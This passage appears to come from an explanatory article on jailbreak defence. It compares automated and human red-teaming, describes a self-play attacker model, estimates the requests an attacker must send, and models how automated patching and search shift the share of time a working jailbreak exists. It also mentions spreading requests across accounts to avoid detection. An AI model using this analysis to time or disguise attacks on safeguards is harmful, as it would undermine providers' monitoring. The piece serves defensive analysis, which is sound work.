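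Few attackers could afford a search of that size, but AISI's staff found working jailbreaks in hours. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had seen a similar difference between automated search and people. In a subset of their tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human red-teamers, taken together, in all of them. More than 500 people took part in that contest, so the result doesn't mean that one person would typically beat the software. Automated attackers are also improving. In August 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model that learns to attack through self-play, practicing against a defending model, and is strongest at prompt injection.

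Defenders have some advantages when both sides automate the search for jailbreaks. They can search privately, with full access to their own safeguards, while attackers must test their attempts on the live system unless they have a copy of those safeguards. On a model where 0.3% of combinations work, a random search would take about 330 combinations on average to find one that succeeds. At eight requests per combination, the attacker would send more than 2,600 requests for dangerous information from accounts that the provider can monitor and ban. Spreading the requests over many accounts makes them harder to notice but adds to the cost.

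Patching is harder to automate completely because every fix must also let harmless requests through. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they also hinder harmless users. An attacker's software can discard failed attempts until one works.

Automation also does little to shorten the time before anyone notices an attack. In the earlier model, if each attack works for W days before it is fixed and the attacker needs V days to get around each fix, the attacker has a working attack for W/(W + V) of the time. Suppose an attack goes unnoticed for seven days, the fix takes one more, and the attacker needs eight days to find a replacement. The attacker then has a working jailbreak half the time. If automation makes both the fix and the attacker's search ten times faster,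 W falls only from 8 days to 7.1, while V falls from 8 to 0.8, and the attacker has a working jailbreak 90% of the time.

To get back to 50%, the defender would have to cut the time a jailbreak goes unnoticed from seven days to about 17 hours. Alternatively, the defender could find the replacement jailbreaks before the attacker does. OpenAI hopes to do this by running its automated search continuously after release.
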